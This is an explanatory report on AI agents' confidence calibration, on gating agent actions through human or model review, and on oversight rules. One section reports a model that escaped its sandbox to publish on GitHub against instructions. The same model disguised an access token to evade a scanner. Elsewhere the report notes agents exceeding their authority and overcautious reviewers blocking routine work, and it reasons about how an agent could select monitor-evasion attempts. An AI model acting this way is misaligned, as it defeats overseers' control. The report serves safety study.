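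The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of coding tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. The agent exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. Qu and colleagues conclude that spelling out the limits tests whether an agent can match its actions to a list, rather than whether it can infer the limits. People seldom write such a list in everyday use, so agents have to infer what they may do, and they can be overconfident about that as well as about whether their plan will work.

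None of these tests included a question about how sure the agent was that an action was allowed. The closest evidence is whether agents consulted the user. Zhang and colleagues' agents did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area.

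This does not show that asking kept the agents within their authority. They may have asked mostly on tasks where the limits were easy to see, and some may have asked only after they had already overstepped. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person might click "yes" to some of them. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers would have to require it in some runs and not in others.

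## Trials of remedies

Researchers test remedies by changing one thing about an agent and comparing its results on the same tasks. They have changed the agent's training, its tools, its decisions during a run and the way it asks users questions. Most trials measured whether the agent's estimates improved, and fewer measured whether it then acted differently.

### Training on the outcome of the whole task

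An agent that learns by trial and error normally earns a reward for completing a task, whatever confidence it stated along the way. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara added a reward for accurate confidence. The training works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes its next action and its confidence, c, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
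2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in the attempt takes that label.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)².
4. The training algorithm compares the results with the average for the six attempts. It makes the agent more likely to repeat actions from successful attempts and confidence statements that earned more than average.

If the true chance of success is p, an agent that states c earns on average

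p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the agent earns most by stating the true probability. With a 30% chance of success, it earns 0.79 on average by stating 30% and 0.43 by stating 90%. The squaring is essential because if the reward were 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would earn most by stating 0% and would learn to give only extreme answers.

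Hathidara tried four variants of this reward on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. Training took 120 rounds of four tasks each, for a total of 2,880 attempts. The agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and it still completed about 20% of its tasks.

Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence was 47.5% before training and between 8% and 16% after it. Stating 5.7% at every step would have brought the ECE close to zero.

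All four variants also included a small bonus for moderate or varied confidence, so none tested the formula alone. In one variant, the bonus was largest at 50% confidence. When the true chance is 5%, that bonus means an answer of about 18% earns the highest expected reward, which may be why the variant's expected calibration error (ECE) did not fall below 0.115.

Training improved discrimination, raising the AUROC for the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that learned only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

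Training made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. He had chosen this comparison as the main test in advance, and no variant passed it. The biggest change was that the agent could tell tasks apart earlier. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

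By the third step, the untrained agent could already rank whole tasks well. Letting it attempt only the half of the tasks it rated highest would have raised its success rate from 20% to 36%, and training did not improve on this. An agent with this ability can decline tasks that are too hard for it. To know when to abandon a plan, it would also need to recognise when its current attempt is going worse than another attempt at the same task would.

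Some evidence suggests that training can teach this too. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. In the household tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model showed a smaller overall gain, from 0.70 to 0.73. However, these are small models in simple environments with clear-cut goals, and Hathidara trained each household variant only once.

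### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool as prompted, and using a tool after being trained to. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it answered wrongly in all three conditions.

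| Questions | Tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often crashes with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something. A passage that shares words with the question can then look like evidence for the answer. The agent may also treat having searched as sufficient checking.

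This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the tool's effect. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Researchers would need to test both tools on the same questions to rule this out. Code can also run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing, and the trained model remained overconfident with the code interpreter, giving its wrong answers an average confidence of 87% or more.

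### Rewards that discourage right answers

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state accurate confidence in their final answers. One reward they tried was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A correct answer with zero confidence therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Under this rule, an agent that states its true chance of being right, p, receives an average reward of p². If it has a 10% chance on hard questions, raising that to 20% increases its average reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 if the reward depended on correctness alone. The agent has little reason to get better at hard questions, because it can do nearly as well by admitting that its answers are wrong.

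Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. With stated confidence q, it pays

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer
- −β₂q² for a wrong answer.

The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a correct answer always scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the weights are equal, the agent still gets its highest expected score by stating its true chance of being correct, and improving its accuracy always raises that score by at least as much as it would without the confidence terms.

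These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Correctness minus a third of the squared error | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The agent with by far the best calibration and discrimination answered only half as many questions correctly. An agent can score well on both measures by failing predictably, so a remedy that improves them may have made the agent worse at its task. The full penalty did not always lower accuracy on these questions. A 7-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate on them under the penalty, but its accuracy on an unfamiliar set fell from 41% to 24%.

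On that unfamiliar set, the margin-separated reward cut ECE by about two-thirds for all three models and raised AUROC by about 0.06, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The higher AUROC shows that the agents had not just lowered every estimate by the same amount. Calibration also improved when the agents switched from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

The same training helped much less on hard mathematics with a code interpreter. On AIME 2024, ECE fell only from 0.69 to 0.57, and AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.55, still close to guessing. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their tasks ended in short answers that a program could mark, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a long coding task.

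### Reconsidering when confidence is low

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that keeps an agent's doubts in its memory and makes it reconsider doubtful actions, without any training. When the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold, it drafts three alternatives, each from a prompt that repeats the doubt it expressed. The system adds up the confidence of matching proposals and carries out the one with the highest total. If confidence is still low and the agent could see only its last five steps, the system shows it the whole history and lets it try again.

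The researchers tested the two parts separately and together on 140 household tasks and 140 tasks in a simulated online shop. They also tested an agent that chose every action by majority vote among six samples, without using its confidence.

| Design | Success on household tasks | Success in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (ReAct) | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
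| Reconsidering when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |

Keeping doubts in memory made the agent's confidence estimates much more accurate, cutting the expected calibration error of its final confidence on household tasks from 0.31 to 0.11. But the agent completed only three more tasks in each set, which could easily be chance. Reconsidering increased task completion far more. Part of that gain probably came from the extra computation, since the majority vote produced more than half of the combined system's improvement.

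The combined system completed 20 household tasks that the standard agent had failed, but failed five that the standard agent had completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. Low confidence made it reconsider whether the object was a pen or a pencil, and it left to search a drawer until it ran out of steps.

Reconsidering can also create overconfidence. In tests of several thresholds, reconsidering raised the agent's confidence at least 91% of the time, and the largest increases often came in runs that went on to fail. In what Zhang and colleagues call "delusional confirmation", an agent that rightly doubts its plan invents a plausible justification, and its confidence jumps from, say, 50% to 90%. The agent might have avoided the failure if it had asked a person at 50%, but at 90% it has no reason to ask.

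A higher threshold makes the system generate more responses. With the whole history available, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that the agent reconsidered from 36% to 77% and the success rate from 88% to 92%, or about six more tasks out of 140. With three alternatives for each reconsidered step, the agent wrote at least 3.3 responses per step on average at the higher threshold. Shorter runs partly offset this increase. On tasks that both agents completed, the combined system took 13.7 steps on average and the standard agent took 16.2.

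### Predicting failure from the whole trajectory

A separate program can also estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, by three of the same researchers, describes one called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It takes the probability that the model assigned to each token as it wrote and computes 48 statistics, which cover how the model's certainty changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the statistics and converts the total into a probability, then predicts whether the run succeeded.

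*Agentic Confidence Calibration* compares these predictions with the agent's own stated confidence on eight sets of questions and tasks, including the three below.

| Questions | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the program | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
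| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the first two sets, the program was clearly better at separating successes from failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, it nearly eliminated the calibration error but was barely better at separating the two, so it had mostly learned that the agent usually fails there.

The program takes almost no computing power and learned from as few as 100 runs. Most of the effort goes into marking those runs as successes or failures. It also needs the token probabilities, which many commercial model providers do not release. Like the word-count classifier that found false successes better than model judges did, it gives a person or a control program information to act on but does not itself change what the agent does.

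The method also scores runs only after they end, which is too late to prevent a deletion. The researchers suggest applying it to unfinished runs. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans a related system that would warn during a run and treat drops in confidence differently depending on what the agent was doing, such as searching or running code.

### Scores that only measure length

A score for a whole run can look informative just because failed runs tend to last longer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on household tasks. He elicited confidence in three ways and scored each run by the geometric mean of its confidence values, which gave AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. When he replaced the confidence values with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. A score based only on the number of steps did better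 than the real confidence values every time, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99.

This casts doubt on some of the other results. In Zhang and colleagues' household tests, the AUROC of the agent's last stated confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.97. But an agent still searching at the 50-step limit has obviously not finished, so a high AUROC at that point does not show that the agent could have recognised the failure earlier. Holistic Trajectory Calibration counts steps among its statistics, so it may also rely partly on length.

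Hathidara found the same problem when he trained agents on recorded runs. In two of three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output matched or beat the trained confidence. Comparing attempts over their first few steps, as he did in the main household tests, largely removes the simple predictor's advantage.

### Asking the user when the request is unclear

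A single confidence score may not show why an agent is unsure. The agent may be unsure because a product is hard to find or because the user did not specify a colour, and only in the second case should it ask the user. Matsnev therefore had agents separately score their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at every step. If the uncertainty score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

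He tested five models on 100 tasks from each of several benchmarks. In two adapted sets, he removed a detail from half the tasks, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full instruction and continued. The table averages his results for the five models. The agent made the right choice if it asked about an incomplete request or did not ask about a complete one.

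| What the agent reported | Right choice, household | Right choice, shop | Success, household | Success, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure, then forgotten | 58% | 32% | 41% | 10% |
| One confidence figure, kept in memory | 63% | 29% | 41% | 8% |
| Separate figures for action and request | 68% | 49% | 37% | 10% |

Separating the two kinds of doubt made agents better at deciding when to ask, though on shopping tasks they still did no better than chance. Matsnev measures the improvement by F1 score, which penalizes both needless questions and missed ones. The new method averaged 0.68 on household tasks, where an agent that asked about every request would have scored 0.67.

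Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked for clarification on 93% of the incomplete household requests, but also on most of the complete ones, and its success rate dropped from 54% to 23%. GPT-5.1's success rate on those tasks rose from 36% to 46%, but it reached 47% with a single confidence figure kept in memory, so the separate confidence figure for the request does not explain the gain.

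None of the three ways of reporting confidence made GPT-5.1 well calibrated. Its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five sets of tasks, and it was overconfident in all of them. Across all the models and task sets, keeping doubts in memory came with a slightly lower success rate (27.8% compared with 28.6%), a less favourable result than Zhang and colleagues obtained.

The success rate fell again, to 27.0%, when agents also had to report their uncertainty about the request. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". In runs that failed only under the new method, he found that agents often wrote at length about whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to the action. The success rate dropped from 32% to 19% on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, but did not fall on the standard household tasks.

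The overall decline of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance, since each average comes from about 2,500 runs and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly one point. The true decline from asking agents about their confidence could also be larger, because even the simplest design in the trial asked for a confidence figure at every step, and the trial included no agents that reported none.

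### Better estimates and better decisions

The evidence that a remedy improves an agent's estimates is generally stronger than the evidence that it improves the agent's decisions.

| Remedy | Does it improve discrimination? | Does it change what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on task outcomes | Yes between tasks, but not reliably between attempts at the same task | Not shown, since household success stayed the same |
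| Margin-separated reward | Yes on factual questions, but little on hard mathematics | Not shown, since accuracy hardly changed |
| Keeping doubts in memory | Perhaps, but run length may explain part of the gain | Little sign of it in success rates |
| Reconsidering below a threshold | Perhaps, with the same doubt about run length | Yes, and it completes more tasks |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Yes on two of the three sets above | No, unless someone acts on the score |
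| Separate doubt about the request | Yes for deciding when to ask, but not clearly for predicting failure | Yes, but it does not complete more tasks |

Recalibration only adjusts the size of the confidence estimates, while reviews that look for bugs may also improve their ranking. A shorter context improved the running totals without involving confidence.

Reconsidering has the best evidence of a useful change in behaviour, but the trial does not show that the agent's confidence was a good guide to when it should reconsider. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent reconsidered most of its steps. The trial did not compare it with an agent that reconsidered the same number of steps, chosen at random. If the random agent completed just as many tasks, the benefit would come from the additional drafts, and a developer could get it without asking for confidence.

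The trials of training methods leave open whether an agent with more accurate estimates of its chances makes better use of them. Hathidara calculated how much success would improve if someone acted only on the agent's most confident steps, but the agent itself could not stop, run a test or ask for help. Giving it a test that uses up a few steps would show whether training leads it to check more often on the tasks it now expects to fail. If it didn't, the agent would have learned to report its chances more accurately but would still be acting as if they were high.

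## What follows for running agents without human review

A common proposal for unattended agents is to let them proceed when they are confident and ask a person when they are not. Kaddour and colleagues describe a version for finished code that would automatically accept patches with high confidence estimates and send the rest to human reviewers. They warn that this is dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated, and their results allow a rough calculation of the danger.

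### A confidence gate on 1,000 tasks

Averaged over the three models in the experiment, agents succeeded on 28% of tasks. Reviewers running on the same models gave 72% of the failed patches a 70% or better chance of success. If a company ran 1,000 such tasks and accepted every patch rated at 70% or higher, it would accept about 518 of the 720 failed patches. If the reviewers looked for bugs, it would accept 45% of the failed patches, or about 324.

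The paper does not report how often successful patches pass the gate, so the table assumes the best case, in which all of them do. The lower half applies the same rates to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

| Success rate | Review | Good patches accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted patches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | None | 280 | 720 | 72% |
| 28% | Ordinary | 280 | 518 | 65% |
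| 28% | Looks for bugs | 280 | 324 | 54% |
| 90% | None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | Ordinary | 900 | 72 | 7% |
| 90% | Looks for bugs | 900 | 45 | 5% |

The real results would probably be worse, because the ordinary reviewers gave good and bad patches similar ratings. If only 72% of the good patches passed, the accepted patches would fail as often as they would with no gate.

These were hard tasks and the models date from late 2025, so 28% is a low success rate for an agent today. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the number of failures that pass ordinary review would drop from 518 to 72, but only because the agent would fail less often. The gate would still stop just 28% of failures. That share could fall if a better agent's remaining mistakes are subtler, or rise if a stronger reviewer finds more of them. A gate should work better for web research, where agents' final estimates ranked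 successes above failures fairly well.

Suppose the company wants 99% of accepted patches to work. Starting from a 90% success rate, the odds of a good patch must rise from 9:1 to 99:1, so good patches must pass the gate 11 times as often as bad ones. In the table's best case, they pass 1.4 times as often under ordinary review and 2.2 times as often when the reviewer looks for bugs. A higher threshold would not help with a model that is nearly always certain. When Gemini 3 Pro gave estimates close to 100%, only about 20% of the patches worked.

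Kaddour and colleagues suggest using estimates made before the work to decide which tasks an agent should attempt, and a search for bugs to decide which patches to accept. They have not tested the combination, and they caution that the bug search does not justify removing human oversight.

### Why a second model may add little

A second reviewer helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 45% of the 720 failures, one reviewer alone lets 324 through. Adding the second reduces that to 146 if their mistakes are independent, or to 259 if the second catches a fifth of the failures that the first missed. If both miss exactly the same failures, all 324 still get through. Knowing each reviewer's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which case applies.

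There is reason to expect different models to make many of the same errors when they review a finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues' three models usually made the same forecast before the work began, and it was usually wrong. Those forecasts don't measure overlap on finished patches, but models from different companies learn from similar text, and they would all be reviewing the same tidy patch.

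Changing what the reviewer sees may help more than changing the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that approves or blocks an agent's actions after reading only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When the developers restored the explanations and tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching actions the user had not authorised. OpenAI reports that its code reviewer found more faults and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the whole project and run code.

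A direct check on the state of the system is even stronger, because it does not depend on whether the work looks right. For the Open Library patch, the check is to search for a suitable book and see whether the results include the Runeberg identifier. Such checks may also explain why agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the customer could see whether the phone worked.

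State checks also miss errors, because they cover only what someone thought to specify. A check on the final booking, for example, would have missed the wrong departure time that Kimi gave its customer. The agent must not be able to edit the check, and it should not be the only one deciding what to test.

### Actions that need approval at any confidence

An agent needs more confidence to act alone as the possible loss grows, according to the rule for when to ask. If asking takes a person one minute, the agent needs 90% confidence when a mistake would waste ten minutes, and more than 99.99% when the loss could be on the scale of PocketOS's.

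A claim of 99.99% confidence is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 consecutive comparable cases without an error. For an error rate below 1 in 10, it would need about 30. Once a company has tested an agent's stated confidence, that confidence can therefore help govern small, reversible actions, but a person should approve large, irreversible ones however confident the agent says it is.

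Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average. They compare this with aviation, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The table shows one way to turn this into rules.

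| Action | Can someone undo it? | Likely loss if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching project files | Nothing to undo | Small | Proceed |
| Editing files under version control | Yes | Small | Proceed, and test before release |
| Changing a shared test system | Usually | Moderate | Proceed after an automatic check, otherwise ask |
| Sending a routine message to a customer | No | Small to moderate | Proceed within fixed limits, otherwise ask |
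| Deleting production data or backups | Often not | Large | A person approves each time |
| Making a large payment or publishing private data | Often not | Large | A person approves each time |

The software around the agent has to enforce these rules, because an agent that misunderstands an action will also misclassify it. The PocketOS agent apparently thought it was deleting test data. In Anthropic's system, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since version control can undo the edits. Shell commands and most other actions go to the reviewing model, which assesses what they would do. If the agent writes and runs a script, the reviewer examines the script's contents.

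Companies can also reduce the number of approvals they need by making more actions reversible, for example by delaying deletions. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If nobody finds a corrupted record until the last good backup has expired, the original can't be recovered.

### What people do with approval prompts

All of this assumes that the person giving approval pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

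Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue can explain that drop, but testers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic system.

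In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Some of the difference arises because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also suggests that they engage more with one substantial question than with a stream of small ones.

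The volume of approval requests makes careful reading unrealistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where an agent can work freely, and 720 would have needed a person's approval. At 30 seconds each, reading those 720 requests would take six hours.

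Waiting for approval also removes much of the reason for using an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent needs frequent approvals. An agent that reaches an approval prompt at midnight may wait until morning. When Claude Code runs from a script with no permission mode set, it by default denies any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance, which is safe but can leave the task unfinished.

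Many people switch the approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had a rule letting shell commands run without approval, and most of them had made it broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

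### Letting a model approve the actions

Both companies now let a separate model approve or block an agent's actions. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026, unless the user has chosen another setting. In Anthropic's experiment, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that it would have allowed.

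The reviewer did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests on real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the developers examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

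OpenAI's reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. In the snapshot, it denied seven of the 720 requests. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. If all seven denials were right and the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests in real use, slightly less than one dangerous request gets through per 10,000 actions. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let nearly 80 through, so it would still need to limit what its agents can access.

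Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of real sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval, counting only sessions that its safety system had flagged. The comparison favours the automatic reviewer, but it does not give the rate of harm in all sessions, and people may choose different modes for different work.

Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if automatic review leaves people only a few decisions, as with the three in OpenAI's snapshot. But fewer prompts are unlikely to be enough, since fresh testers also missed most of the commands. Requiring the person to type the database's name would demand more attention than a click, though the experiment did not test this.

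Some users already vary how closely they supervise their agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, describes an engineer who leaves three or four sessions running and checks on them occasionally. But when the agent reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he reads each review himself.

### The cost of too much caution

An agent that stops at every doubt is of little use, and stricter review blocks more ordinary actions. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5% of ordinary actions, or 17 in a session of 200. The second stage reduces this to 0.4%, less than one per session, but raises the share of overreaching actions that are missed from 6.6% to 17%.

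A confidence gate has the same problem. If the agent succeeds on 90% of 1,000 tasks and 28% of both good and bad patches fall below the threshold, the human reviewer receives 252 good patches and 28 bad ones. Because nine out of ten reviews find nothing wrong, reviewers learn to stop looking for errors.

Excessive caution can also make a system less safe. OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy. A stricter reviewer gives no protection if it leads a developer to turn off all permission checks. Caution is better applied to the cases in the bottom rows of the table of rules. When version control can undo a small edit, even a fairly error-prone agent may do best to make the edit and test the result.

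### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

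- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

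These categories would probably cover an agent that screened job applicants but not an ordinary coding agent, however much damage it could do to a company's database. Even for agents that are covered, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some law enforcement and border uses are exempt from this check.

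The word "effectively" leaves unclear whether a person who approves almost everything meets the requirement. The Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines this provision and finds that responsibility for dealing with the bias falls unevenly on the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

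A stop button also has limits for agents. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for most people to notice it. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish, so the agent has to be designed to stop in "a safe state".

### What developers promise for long runs

Developers' commitments cover coding agents, but they are voluntary. The most detailed 2026 statement on long tasks is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI had not predicted from its tests, and the company paused access.

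In one case, the model improved a method for training small language models. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the public project's instructions for contributors were to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, got out, and published the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

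In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, explaining in its comments that this was to get past the scanner. A reviewer that approves actions one at a time could accept each step without seeing their combined purpose. Asking the model how confident it was would not have helped either, since nothing suggests that it misjudged its chances of success.

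OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, after finding that its models became worse at this during long runs. It built new tests from the failures and gave users better ways to inspect a session.

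When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. "Low severity" is a reasonable description of the outcome, but it understates the potential harm. OpenAI restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention since, but it doesn't report what share of misbehaviour the safeguards catch, and it had only several weeks of experience when it made that statement.

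Anthropic sets a simpler limit. It says Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Its reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, so a user who wants to take such an action has to run it personally or leave automatic mode. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

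### Self-knowledge in the wrong hands

A model that hides its intentions would also benefit from knowing its limits. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step can reveal the attack, so an agent that can predict its failures is more dangerous than one that can't. The same is true of an agent that tries to escape supervision or acquire resources for itself.

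Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to slip past a monitor, and 20 of them would work. An agent that thinks nearly all of them would work tries one at random and is caught 80% of the time. An agent that correctly gives each a 20% chance may never try if being caught has serious consequences. But an agent that can recognise the 20 that would work can use them and avoid the rest.

The greatest danger comes from discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which tasks it will succeed at, which a confidence gate also depends on. Better calibration can add to that danger. A harmful agent that lowered its estimates of success could become more selective about what it attempts, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did with its coding contracts. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but that calibration could improve quickly.

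Correcting overconfidence could also help a harmful agent. That is a real drawback, but it does not justify leaving agents overconfident. Overconfidence is already common in ordinary coding work, whereas the advantage to a harmful agent has so far mostly been inferred from experiments like the one with coding contracts. Anthropic also says it does not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. Misuse is still a risk, though, because a person can give an agent a harmful goal.

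A company may be able to avoid part of this drawback by showing the predictions of a separate program, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, only to the people or software supervising the agent. The supervisors would get a warning without the agent learning more about its own limits. Restricted access tokens, delayed deletions and checks on the state of the system don't depend on the agent's self-knowledge, so they remain useful whether the agent is mistaken or malicious.

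Barkan and colleagues propose measuring the danger directly by asking models to estimate how likely they are to succeed at getting harmful code past a monitor. Comparing those estimates with the results would show how well a model can recognise which attempts would work.
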